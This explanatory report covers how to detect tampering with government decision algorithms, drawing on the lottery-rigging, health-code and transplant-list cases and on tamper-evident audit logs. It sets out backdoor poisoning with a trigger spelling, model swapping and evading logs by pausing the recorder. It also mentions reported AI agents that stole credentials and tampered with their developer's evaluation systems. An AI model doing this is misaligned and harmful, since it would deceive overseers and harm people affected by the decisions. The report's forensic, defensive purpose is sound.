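# Detecting tampering with government decision algorithms after the fact

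## What counts as tampering with a government decision algorithm?

Governments use software to score benefit claims, allocate donor organs, assign judges to cases and recommend whether to detain someone. A decision algorithm is any software whose output makes or shapes an official decision about a person. Some apply rules that people wrote, such as an income limit. Others use machine learning, in which a training program works through past cases and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the resulting model predicts the known outcomes well. The weights determine what the model does with a new case.

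Tampering is a deliberate, concealed change to a decision algorithm, its data, its settings or its outputs. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define the opposite, integrity, as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". They are concerned with the most advanced general-purpose models, but the definition applies equally well to a simple scoring program.

Three kinds of tampering come up most often. Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. Model substitution means running a different model or version from the one that officials approved or a vendor advertised. Insider manipulation is tampering by someone with legitimate access, such as an official, a programmer or a vendor's employee. The categories overlap, since an insider can also poison data or swap a model, usually more easily than an outsider.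 The amount of real-world evidence for each also differs. Most confirmed cases involve ordinary software and databases, while most research on poisoning uses laboratory models.

### The path of a decision

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a month and uses a machine-learned model to score each one for fraud risk. Each month, about 2,000 claims score above a fixed threshold and are flagged for investigation. The outcome of each claim depends on a chain of steps, some of which happened long before the claim arrived.

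| Stage | What happens at the agency | How tampering can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Staff gather past claims and the result of each investigation | Someone plants, alters or relabels examples |
| Training | A program computes the weights from those examples | Someone changes the training code or its settings |
| Approval | Officials test the model on claims held back from training and sign off one version | Someone edits the test results, or submits a model that misbehaves only outside the test |
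| Installed model | Technicians copy the approved file to the live system | Someone installs a different file |
| Settings and thresholds | The agency sets the cut-off score and any exemptions | Someone moves the cut-off or slips in an exemption |
| Case data | The claimant's income, household and bank details enter the system | Someone falsifies the details before scoring |
| Output | The model computes a score and the software raises a flag, or doesn't | Someone alters the score or deletes the flag |
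| Official's decision | A caseworker investigates the claim or pays it | Someone overrides the flag and enters a false reason |
| Stored record | A database keeps the claim, score, flag and decision | Someone rewrites the record afterwards |

Only the first two stages differ in a rule-based system. Policy staff write the rules and a programmer turns them into code, so an attacker would edit the code.

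The installed model is a file, so it is comparatively easy to check. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, that shows who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual defence, which is to store the hashes of approved models offline in a read-only database and regularly compare them with the hashes of the models in use. A swapped file would fail the next comparison if it was still in place.

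The same comparison cannot detect a fault that was already in the model when officials approved it. A model poisoned before approval will match its stored hash, because that hash was computed from the poisoned model.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, mostly on image recognition, classifies poisoning attacks by their aim. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse overall. Targeted poisoning makes it misjudge particular cases. Backdoor poisoning gives it a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, that stays dormant until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and carry the label the attacker wants, so that the model learns to associate the two. At the benefits agency, the trigger could be an odd spelling in the employer field,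 with every planted example marked "no fraud". Tests on ordinary claims would not reveal the backdoor, because those claims don't contain the odd spelling.

The attacker need not work at the agency. Cinà and colleagues point out that organisations often collect training data from outside sources because gathering and labelling their own costs too much, or they download a ready-made model and adapt it (fine-tuning). Others send their data to a contractor and get a finished model back. These customers can test the model's accuracy on their own data, but a backdoored model can score well on that test.

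Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning is harder to uncover than an attack on conventional software. Security tools can flag an altered line of code, but poisoned training examples only leave the model with slightly different weights.

### Fifty claims a month

Now suppose an insider at the agency wants to shield 50 claims a month from investigation, all of which the system would otherwise flag. That is one in 40 flagged claims and one in 2,000 of all claims. Raising the threshold would work poorly because it frees the claims that score just above the current threshold, and the insider's 50 may score near the top. Four other methods let the insider choose which claims escape.

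An insider can **poison the training data** by adding invented past claims with the odd employer spelling, all marked as honest, before the next retraining. Once the agency installs the retrained model, accomplices use the same spelling in their own claims. This method is slow, and the insider can't be sure that the model will learn the pattern. The planted rows may survive in the training set, and they match no real claimant in older backups or payment files. The data store's access log may also show who added them.

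The insider can **swap the model** by training a private version with the exemption built in and installing it over the approved one. The file's hash then no longer matches the approved model's, its modification date is new, and the system's logs may contain the command that fetched the replacement. If the insider restores the approved file after each monthly run, the hash matches again, and the only places left to look for evidence are the logs and any backup taken while the replacement was installed.

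**The insider can falsify the case data.** The night before scoring, the insider lowers the income figure on the 50 claims, then restores it the next day. The model, code and threshold stay as approved. The database's edit history could expose the change. So could an independent record, meaning evidence of the correct outcome that the suspected system could not have altered, such as an employer's filing with the tax office.

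**The insider cancels flags.** The model flags all 2,000 claims, and the insider then clears 50 of them. The clearest sign is a stored score above the threshold with no investigation attached. If the insider also lowers the stored score, the record looks consistent, but rerunning the approved model on the same case data will produce a different score.

Someone can falsify data or cancel flags without knowing anything about machine learning, and even a perfect examination of the model would not reveal it. An investigator who starts with the model because it seems mysterious could easily spend months on the wrong part of the system.

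### Error, drift and orders from above

A wrong decision is weak evidence of tampering, because wrong decisions often have innocent causes. Edwards and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hospital model that advises on whether patients need surgery. It works well, then suddenly starts to give bad advice, and several patients die. The paper lists six possible explanations, which could look the same to hospital staff. Three are malicious: someone replaced the model, someone poisoned it gradually, or it was malicious from the start and lay dormant. The other three are benign: an update to a software library may have disrupted the system, a recent code change may have broken the step that prepares patient data, or new input features may have made the model less accurate.

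Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include this caution in their list of causes. Alongside poisoning, backdoors and model substitution, they list a null hypothesis, in which a model that works as built produces a harmful result without any attack. They also list drift, a gradual change that makes a once-sound system go wrong. At the benefits agency, drift would come from changes in the claims. As rents rose or a new kind of casual work spread, scores would gradually move up or down even though nobody had changed the system.

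The model file, the settings and the pattern of affected claims help to tell these apart. Drift leaves the file and settings unchanged and usually affects many claims slightly, while the insider's scheme affects 50 claims a lot. But falsified case data also leave the file unchanged, so a hash that matches the original file's doesn't establish drift. A programmer's honest mistake changes the file, sometimes in a way that looks like sabotage.

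Tampering differs from a mistake in that it is intentional. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave behind, observe that developers still train models largely by trying different configurations and keeping the most successful. A model may therefore have an odd property that nobody chose. They conclude that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone put a property there on purpose. Evidence of intent usually has to come from elsewhere, such as messages, payments or a deliberately deleted log.

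Orders from the agency's own leadership are harder to classify. If the director orders staff to exempt a certain group of claimants, and the order goes through the normal approval process and stays on file, it is a change of policy. It may be unfair or even unlawful, but it isn't tampering, because nobody hid it. If the director gives the same order in private while the agency goes on publishing the old rule, the change is deliberate and concealed. It then counts as tampering, even though everyone who carried it out had permission to touch the system. Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "secret or unauthorized" covers this case because either condition is enough. Technical checks help least here, because the login is valid, the signature is genuine, and the installed file is the one the director approved. An investigator would need a record, outside the director's control, of what the agency had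 told the public or a court about how the system worked.

### Who could do it

Outsiders have to break in or influence the training data from outside, for instance by submitting claims that later become training examples. Vendors can tamper much more easily because they may train the model, hold the only copy of the weights and send out updates. The agency may then never have the file it would need to check. Within the agency, a database administrator can edit case data, a data scientist can alter the training set and a caseworker can override flags, so the method of tampering often narrows the list of suspects. Their superiors can have them do any of this, and may also decide how long the agency keeps its logs.

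AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves and can change files and settings, are a newer possible source of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned agents, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, among the main threats to the integrity of AI systems, along with hostile states, human insiders and terrorist groups. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that in July 2026 its own agents stole credentials and tampered with the company's cloud environment, targeting the automated systems that evaluate its models. An agency that lets an agent maintain its scoring software gives it an insider's access. If the agent works under an employee's account, the log will list the agent's actions under the employee's name.

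### From "something changed" to proof

Someone who suspects tampering may want to establish four things, the easiest of which is that something changed. If the agency kept a hash of the approved model, a mismatch with the hash of the model in use is enough to show this.

Finding out what changed takes more work. An investigator can compare two versions of ordinary code line by line and read the difference, but comparing two model files yields a long list of differing weights, which explains almost nothing. It is more practical to run both models on the same claims and see which claims they treat differently. This exposes the insider's swapped model only if some of the test claims contain the odd spelling.

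Identifying who made a change is even harder. A log can link the change to an account, but the account may be shared or stolen. Investigators can sometimes identify the programmer of ordinary malicious software by coding style, but Edwards and colleagues note that this fails for model files, which contain none of the programmer's code. They also want investigators to ask whether the change was authorised, which can be determined only from the agency's rules and paperwork.

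Proof for a court is the most demanding, because the investigator must be able to defend every step against a hostile expert. Edwards and colleagues set out five principles for digital evidence. The data must be unchanged since collection, or as close to unchanged as possible, and the investigators must document known errors, use published and accepted methods, get the same result when they repeat the work, and have enough experience. Well-meaning people can easily break the first principle. For example, a technician who discovers the swapped model and immediately restores the approved one, to protect the next month's claims, may destroy the only copy of the evidence.

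Investigators need not reach these findings in order. For example, a colleague may give them a name before they know what the person did.

AI forensics, the research field that deals with such questions, is the investigation of AI systems themselves. Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, distinguish it from the older practice of using AI as a tool in forensic work. They consider a neural network easier to examine than classical software in one respect, because its computation runs through standard layers in a fixed order. But its behaviour comes from its training data, so an investigator without those data lacks much of the explanation.

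Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their account around this kind of access. They imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model holds the weights and training data, and can trace the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm, which has logs and prompts but no weights, reaches medium confidence. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs, and reaches low confidence. A benefits agency that rents its model from a vendor would be in the firm's position, and a claimant's lawyer would be in the regulator's position or a worse one. The vendor would be best able to explain a fault, but may also have the most to lose by explaining it.

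Baggili and Behzadan named the field only in 2019, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that it has since fragmented more than it has consolidated. They present their own procedure as a first framework that nobody has yet tried on a body of real investigations. Staeves and colleagues reviewed the questions an investigator might ask and judged that existing methods can establish whether someone replaced a model during installation and when odd behaviour first appeared. Finding alterations in a large training set requires better tools, because there is too much data for people to read and automatic searches for anomalies are too unreliable. They know of no forensic technique for working out what a given alteration did to the finished model.

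The researchers advise starting with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and treating the model itself as a last resort. The ratings are their own judgement, and they checked their catalogue of traces against only one real case, the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car hit a pedestrian. The public file contained 30 items of evidence about the AI system. Most were written policies, technical descriptions and audits, and a few were recordings of what the system had sensed and how it had responded. The file contained no training sets or model files.

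## Which manipulations have come to light, and how?

Three well-documented cases came to light in different ways, and none involves machine learning. In the United States, a programmer rigged lottery draws for years. In the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, officials misused COVID health codes. In Houston, prosecutors accuse a surgeon of falsifying entries on a liver transplant list, and the case is still open.

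### Eddie Tipton and the state lotteries

Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, a non-profit in Iowa that runs Powerball and other games for its member states. He also wrote the program that picked the winning numbers for several games, and the association sold computers running it to state lotteries. A lottery draw determines who gets a public payout, though without judging anyone. Some courts use a similar random draw to assign judges to cases.

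A computer usually produces random numbers by applying a formula to a starting number called a seed. Anyone who knows both the seed and the formula can work out the result, so the seed has to be unpredictable. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the state's lottery machines contained an altered file that replaced the unpredictable seed when a draw took place after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was also day 147, 327 or 363 of the year (May 27, November 23 or December 29, except in leap years). The file then computed its seeds from facts that Tipton could know in advance, such as the name of the machine and the range of numbers in the game. All other draws were random. This was a backdoor triggered by the date and time, although Tipton wrote it by hand instead of training it into a model.

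Tipton helped deliver three machines to Wisconsin in 2004, sometimes connected to them remotely for maintenance, and took part in a software update in late 2007. That December he gave a friend, Robert Rhodes, index cards with several series of numbers and told him to play them all in Wisconsin's Megabucks game, making sure to cover the draw on December 29. Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot, took the cash option, received $783,257.72 after tax and shared it with Tipton.

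The lottery association had an outside firm check its code before states used it. Rhodes later told investigators that Tipton claimed to have compiled the program on camera while an auditor watched online, but to have substituted his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. A checksum is a number computed from a file's contents, and the simpler kinds catch accidental damage but not deliberate forgery. The details are uncertain because Rhodes, who had an agreement with prosecutors, was repeating what a friend had told him. But analysts later confirmed that the file on the machines was not the one the association had sent for checking.

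Suspicion began with a different jackpot, a $16.5 million Hot Lotto prize. Tipton bought the winning ticket at a shop in Des Moines on December 23, 2010, six days before the draw. Nobody claimed the prize until November 2011, when a Canadian phoned the Iowa Lottery. *Iowa officials relieved as seven-year saga starting with suspicious Hot Lotto ends* (Boshart, 2017) reports that the caller knew the ticket's 15-digit number but described the purchase in a way that didn't match the shop's video. Lawyers for a trust in Belize then presented the ticket a little more than an hour before the deadline, but they didn't name the buyer, and the lottery refused to pay.

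Detectives had the shop's recording from the start but held it back to test false claims against it. They released part of it on October 9, 2014. Within a week, a Maine lottery employee suggested that the buyer was Tipton.

The prosecutors' case at the 2015 trial was circumstantial. The Iowa Supreme Court's opinion, published on FindLaw as *State of Iowa, Appellee, v. Eddie Tipton, Appellant*, describes the evidence. Colleagues recognised Tipton's voice and mannerisms on the recording. He had entered the draw room on November 20, 2010, to change the computers' clocks, while a faulty security camera was capturing only about one second in every minute. He had also told a co-worker that he knew how to install a self-destructing rootkit, a hidden program that changes how a computer works. Prosecutors argued that he could have installed one from a thumb drive during that visit. They couldn't check,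 because the lottery's operators had already retired and wiped both machines that might have made the draw. The jury convicted him of tampering and of trying to claim the prize by fraud, and he was sentenced to ten years. The ABA Journal reports that his lawyer could still say that December that there was "absolutely no evidence" of altered computers.

By then a state agent had seized the Wisconsin machines. The state lottery had taken them out of service in autumn 2013 and kept them in locked storage, apparently untouched, until the seizure on September 25, 2015. In January 2016 a consultant, Herb Delahanty, reported the results of an analysis he had done with a security company. After finding the altered file and its three conditions, he searched past Megabucks draws for any that met them. He found four, held on December 29, 2007, November 22, 2008, May 27, 2009, and December 29, 2010.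 When he recreated the conditions of each draw on the original machines, they produced the exact winning numbers.

This was far better evidence than the jury had seen because it showed what someone had changed, when the change took effect and what it did. It also suggests that prosecutors may have been wrong about the method in the Iowa case. Tipton had rigged machines through the lottery software since at least 2007. According to Rhodes, the altered code spread whenever someone copied that software to another machine, so Tipton may not have needed a thumb drive in November 2010.

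The Press Herald reported in April 2016 that investigators had linked six prizes to Tipton, all drawn on November 23 or December 29 between 2005 and 2011. In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court overturned his conviction because of unjustified delays in the investigation, according to the Associated Press article *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017). Radio Iowa reported that the court threw out the tampering charge because it was filed too late and ordered a new trial on the ticket charge. The ruling had little effect because Tipton had already agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge covering several states. That August a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

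Investigators never recovered the software from the Iowa machines, which had been wiped. The court described the wiping as routine, but a lottery official told Boshart that Tipton had been wiping computers as he realised people were on his trail. Wisconsin's machines were such important evidence because he had not been able to reach them.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

During the pandemic, a phone app in China gave each person a coloured health code. Green allowed entry to public places and transport, while red meant the person was or might be infected and had to quarantine. In June 2022, people with savings in four rural banks in Henan province found that their codes had turned red. The banks had shut their online services in April and were refusing withdrawals, and many depositors were travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money.

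China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports the city disciplinary authorities' finding that Feng Xianbin, a department head in the epidemic control centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, decided to give the depositors red codes. They had two other officials and a manager at the city's data company carry this out. The authorities counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, of whom 446 had come to the city and scanned codes at venues there, while 871 were elsewhere.

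The victims noticed almost immediately, because people with a red code are turned away at the door. They also had good reason to think the code was false, because they had followed the rules on testing and travel and the people affected were depositors at the same banks. Some complained online and others went to the press. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes a woman whose code turned red on June 14, along with those of four relatives registered at the same address. All five codes turned green again that day, after heavy media coverage. Another depositor, in Qingdao, had first seen a red code on June 11, so the known manipulation lasted only days.

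The authorities opened an inquiry that week and announced punishments the next. They dismissed Feng, demoted Zhang and gave the other three formal demerits. They also named who had ordered the change and gave the number of people affected, but readers have to rely on the city's own disciplinary authorities for these findings. The authorities did not explain how health officials had obtained the banks' customer lists, and a lawyer told Sixth Tone that any legal liability was still to be decided.

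A few weeks later, the manipulation seemed to be happening again. In Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), nine depositors from different provinces reported new red codes on July 8. One saw hers at 6 a.m., phoned the city's hotline two hours later and had a green code within minutes. The city's data bureau blamed a system upgrade the night before and said it had fixed the fault by 8 a.m. Her account fits that explanation, because she called at about the time of the repair, but it also fits a second manipulation that someone reversed whenever a victim complained. An upgrade fault should also have affected people without money in the four banks, so an investigator would need to know how many of them received red codes that night to tell the two explanations apart.

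### The Houston transplant list

Hospitals in the United States enter their transplant patients in a national database maintained by the United Network for Organ Sharing. Each entry includes criteria for an acceptable donor, such as minimum and maximum age and weight. When a liver becomes available, the software skips every patient whose criteria rule out the donor. These criteria have a proper medical use, since an organ from a large adult may not fit a small child. But if a doctor sets them so that almost no donor qualifies, the patient stays on the list as "active" and receives no offers.

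Prosecutors say that John Stevenson Bynon Jr. made false statements in patients' medical records at Memorial Hermann, a Houston hospital where he directed abdominal transplants. *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, lists five counts, each with a maximum of five years in prison. Patients, their families and other members of the medical team allegedly did not know about the entries.

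*Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records* (Associated Press, 2026) describes what happened to the five patients in the indictment, which covers March 2023 to March 2024. One patient was ineligible for offers for about 149 days and died in February 2024. Another was ineligible for about 69 days and died during transplant surgery in December 2023. A third, who urgently needed a liver, died two days after the alleged false entry. The remaining two received transplants at other hospitals.

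The practice may have begun much earlier. *Memorial Hermann doctor admitted to altering transplant list, records show* (Miller, 2024) gives examples from before the charged period, taken from a federal inspection report that Miller obtained. One patient's entry allowed donors aged up to 80 in November 2022, before Bynon changed the maximum to eight. In February 2018 another patient could receive a liver from a donor weighing 15 to 200 pounds, and later that year the minimum rose to 150. Law & Crime reports that one entry specified a toddler weighing 300 pounds as the donor.

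The hospital said it first learned of the problem on March 22, 2024, when the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which manages the country's organ donation programme, told it about "inappropriate changes" to donor criteria. The network could see the entries because they were in the national database rather than only in the hospital's own files. In its statement to Miller, the hospital did not explain what prompted the network to look, so it is unclear whether a routine check, a tip or a complaint exposed the changes. Within days the hospital suspended its liver programme and removed Bynon from his leadership role. It has since limited access to the database and now has a second person validate each entry.

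Bynon told federal inspectors that he had changed the criteria to ensure that patients were "safely transplanted", and his lawyer maintains that everything he did was lawful and in good faith. ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records says he did it* (2026) describes a motion to dismiss the charges, in which Bynon argues that the five patients were too ill for surgery and that he kept them on the active list until their health improved. He also argues that this was consistent with the organ network's COVID-19 guidance.

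The database can therefore show what changed, but the trial will depend on whether the entries were false statements or a doctor's way of putting a patient on hold. Medical notes and messages are more likely to contain evidence of which they were. A judge in a related civil matter ordered Bynon to preserve his emails and texts, according to Becker's Hospital Review. No verdict had been reported by August 2026, when Parker, Saavedra and Martinez (2026) wrote in *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* that he was due back in federal court on August 20.

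### What exposed them

Nobody uncovered these manipulations by examining an algorithm. Iowa's investigation started with a caller who didn't know how the winning ticket had been bought, and the shop's video came from equipment that Tipton didn't control. In Zhengzhou, the victims knew where they had been. The Houston hospital heard from an outside organisation that could read the same entries.

Inspecting the software would have been useful only in the lottery case, and even there an ordinary test could easily have missed the fault. A tester who ran the program on a Monday in March would have seen random numbers. Looking for odd patterns in the results would hardly have worked either, because only four of the about 314 Megabucks draws from the first rigged one to the last were rigged. Investigators needed to compare the installed file with the approved one, or run the installed file with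 the clock set to one of the three dates.

In Houston, the matching software worked as designed when it passed over patients whose criteria excluded the donor, so an audit of the software would have found nothing wrong. The same seems true of Zhengzhou, where the inquiry described officials assigning red codes to chosen people, not rewriting the app's rules. To detect either manipulation, an investigator would have had to check whether the entries were true, by comparing a person's health code with their tests and movements, or by asking a transplant patient's medical team whether they would really refuse a liver from a nine-year-old.

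How long each manipulation lasted had a lot to do with what its victims could see. A person with a false red code finds out when they try to enter a station. A patient who never receives an organ offer can't tell tampering from the ordinary wait for a scarce organ. The lottery's other players had even less reason to suspect tampering, since nearly all of them expected to lose.

### Cases nobody has found

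Known cases are a poor sample of all cases because they leave out the manipulations that no one noticed. The lottery fraud shows how large this bias can be. States paid out five of the six prizes that investigators linked to Tipton, at a cost of nearly $3 million. Those five came to light only because the claim on the sixth, in Iowa, raised suspicion. If a more convincing person had claimed the Iowa ticket, all six might have remained undetected.

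Texas investigators had a chance to uncover the rigging in 2006, when they heard that Tipton's brother, Tommy, had $500,000 in consecutively marked banknotes. He told them, truthfully, that the money came from a Colorado lottery prize, and they didn't know that his brother had written the program that drew the numbers. The rigging continued after Iowa's lottery called in detectives on November 15, 2011. Tommy Tipton won another jackpot in Oklahoma that year. All six rigged draws fell on November 23 or December 29, so that one must have come after the detectives started work.

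Some altered draws produced no suspicious winner. The complaint connects only one of the four Wisconsin draws to a prize. In December 2010, Rhodes had second thoughts while buying tickets and skipped some of the number series on his cards, including the one that won. The tampering had worked, but there was no payment to trace, and investigators learned of it only from the surviving machines and from Rhodes.

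Discovered cases can prove that a method works and that particular safeguards failed to stop it, but judging how common the method is also requires some estimate of how often investigators catch it. Suppose 100 officials falsify data and 100 attackers plant backdoors in models. If investigators discover one in five of the falsifications but only one in 100 of the backdoors, the public will hear of 20 falsifications and one backdoor, even though the two were equally common.

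No government has publicly confirmed finding a backdoor in a machine-learned model that it used to make decisions about people. The nearest known cases involve code or settings that people can read, such as Tipton's file or the trading models that a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma is accused of secretly adjusting. Such backdoors may be rare, because officials who can type a false age limit into a database or have a colleague turn a code red have no need to poison a training set. Investigators may also miss most of them, because a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests and, as Staeves and colleagues found, the methods for examining models after the fact are still immature. Unless agencies regularly search their models for backdoors with methods that work, the absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the models are clean.

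## Can audit logs be trusted as evidence?

An audit log is a running record of what a system did, who changed it and when. Investigators usually ask for it first, but people who can alter a decision algorithm can often alter an ordinary log too. To work as evidence, a log must hold enough detail to reconstruct a decision, and someone outside the agency must be able to tell whether anyone has edited the log since.

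### Replaying one decision

If a claimant asks the benefits agency why its system flagged her two years ago, the most direct check is to replay the decision by rerunning the same model on the same data. A full reconstruction needs seven items.

| Item in the log | Example for one claim | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Income, household and bank details at the moment of scoring | If an insider changed the income and later restored it, the replay gives a different score and nobody knows why |
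| Model version | Hash of the model file | The investigator may replay the wrong model |
| Settings | Cut-off score, exemptions, software versions | The score matches but the flag doesn't |
| Random seed | Seed used to pick claims for random spot checks | Nobody can repeat the selection |
| Output | Score and flag as the model produced them | The replay has nothing to match |
| Human override | The caseworker's decision, reason and time | A cancelled flag looks like a flag that never existed |
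| Identity behind each change | The person who changed the data, settings or model | Investigators know what changed but not whom to ask |

Organisations often have most of these items but keep them in different places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to piece together experiment records, configuration files and email threads to find out which version the customer was using. The paper proposes a single log that also covers approvals, emergency fixes and who had permission to change the live system. However, a typed name is weak evidence of who gave an approval. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which presents a log for AI agents, calls for each human approval to carry a digital signature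 tied to the specific action.

A replay can also differ slightly from the original result when nobody has tampered with anything. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZKBoost* that XGBoost, a popular program for building scoring models from tables of data, can produce different results on different hardware. A difference in the sixth decimal place is therefore much weaker evidence of tampering than a flag that disappears.

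### Chaining the entries

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes ways to make back-dating a document infeasible, even if the company that stamps it helps. One of these, now known as a hash chain, links each record to the one before.

The benefits agency's log would begin with a fixed starting value. When the system writes the first entry, it would hash the entry together with that value and store the result. It would then hash each new entry together with the previous hash. In symbols, hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁), where eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. If an insider changes entry 500 from "flagged" to "not flagged", its stored hash no longer matches. If the insider replaces that hash, the stored hash for entry 501 no longer matches either, so the insider has to recompute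 every hash up to the end of the log to hide the change.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype log that hashed and signed a batch of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple processor. An insider who controlled the log and its signing key could rewrite a month of claims about as quickly, and the new chain would be internally consistent.

The remedy is to give a recent hash to someone the insider can't reach. A rewritten chain will end in a different hash, so comparing it with the outside copy will reveal the change. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested publishing the hash in a daily newspaper advertisement, because libraries in many places would keep the paper on microfilm. The company Surety has used this scheme since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain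 or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 with that day's hash circled in the New York Times.

A chain is slow to check because an investigator verifying one old entry may have to work through every entry between it and the published hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta solved this with a tree of hashes, usually called a Merkle tree. With four entries, the system hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into a single top hash, which it publishes. To prove that entry 1 is in the log, the agency provides the hash of entry 2 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. Anyone can then recompute the top hash and compare it with the published one.

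Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with modern 32-byte hashes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one entry in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, while their hash tree did it in 3 kilobytes. A claimant can also confirm that her entry is in the log without seeing anyone else's, because the proof contains only hashes of the other entries.

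Crosby and Wallach assumed that the organisation keeping the log might be dishonest, which suits a case where the agency itself is under suspicion. It could keep two logs and show different ones to different inquirers, so they added a second kind of proof, which shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order. Tampering can stay hidden unless outside auditors regularly collect the published hashes, compare them and demand these proofs.

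A hash function that is safe today may also become breakable while the law still requires an agency to keep its records. Bayer and colleagues showed how to renew a time-stamp by using a newer method to stamp both the document and its old certificate before the old method fails.

These techniques are well established. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees at internet scale. Recent proposals for AI systems mostly adapt the same techniques to new kinds of log entry. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. It sends its latest hash to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, for $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every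 attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms.

The benefits agency would pay $2.30 a month if it made one entry per claim. It may not need a blockchain, since Bindschaedler and colleagues think a trusted time-stamping service can be cheaper and simpler when both sides agree on one in advance. The national audit office could also store the hashes. A copy inside the agency would not be enough. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs its own tamper-evident log.

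### False entries and silent periods

A tamper-evident log shows whether an entry has changed since someone wrote it, but not whether the entry was true. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user could insert garbage, which the log would preserve. If the Houston transplant list had used a Merkle tree, it would have kept a maximum donor age of eight just as securely as a maximum of 80. Software can also generate false entries by accident, as the Horizon accounting system did at Britain's Post Office.

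The log also can't preserve events it never received, a problem that Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly leave out of their design. Suppose the insider stops the recorder for ten minutes, cancels 50 flags and restarts the recorder. The next entry links correctly to the last one, so the chain is intact. The agency could make such gaps visible by having the log write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens. An investigator could also compare the log with a system the insider doesn't control, such as the bank's payment records. If the bank made 50 payments with no matching decisions in the log, something bypassed the log.

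Entries can also be lost by accident. To avoid delay, many systems release a decision just before saving its log entry. Beshane shows that a crash in between leaves the decision without a record. Waiting until the entry was on disk raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut the prototype's capacity from about 27,000 decisions a second to about 240. That might be too slow for a busy website, but the benefits agency could still process a month's claims in about seven minutes.

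Log entries are most at risk before an outsider holds a hash that covers them. If the agency sends its latest hash to the audit office at midnight, an insider who cancels flags at 2 p.m. has ten hours to rewrite the log. After midnight, the same edit would be detectable. Sending the hash every hour shortens this period but doesn't eliminate it. Once attackers fully control the computer, they can write false new entries with valid hashes and signatures, so only the entries covered by hashes that outsiders already held remain reliable.

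A mismatched hash proves that the log has changed, but an investigator can't use it to recover the original entry. That requires a full copy, which a blockchain that stores only 32-byte hashes doesn't contain.

### Assigning judges by computer

Many courts use software to assign cases so that nobody can steer a case to a friendly judge. These programs are much simpler than machine-learned models, but outsiders in Bulgaria, Georgia and Hungary have still struggled to check them.

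A clean audit log can't rule out manipulation if the manipulation could have left no trace. In March 2013, a committee of Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council, which oversees the courts, began inspecting the case-assignment software at three large courts, with two non-governmental organisations and an independent IT expert present. *Huge Scandal in the Supreme Judicial Council*, by the Bulgarian legal organisation BILI, reports that the president of one of the courts, who also sat on the council, disputed the committee's authority, and the council gave future checks to a different committee. BILI nevertheless published its conclusions in *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible*. It concluded that someone could manipulate the programs at the Supreme Administrative Court and Sofia City Court without leaving a trace, but that the third court's software was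 adequately secure. BILI had made only a few visits and lacked some information, and it found an opportunity for manipulation rather than an actual case.

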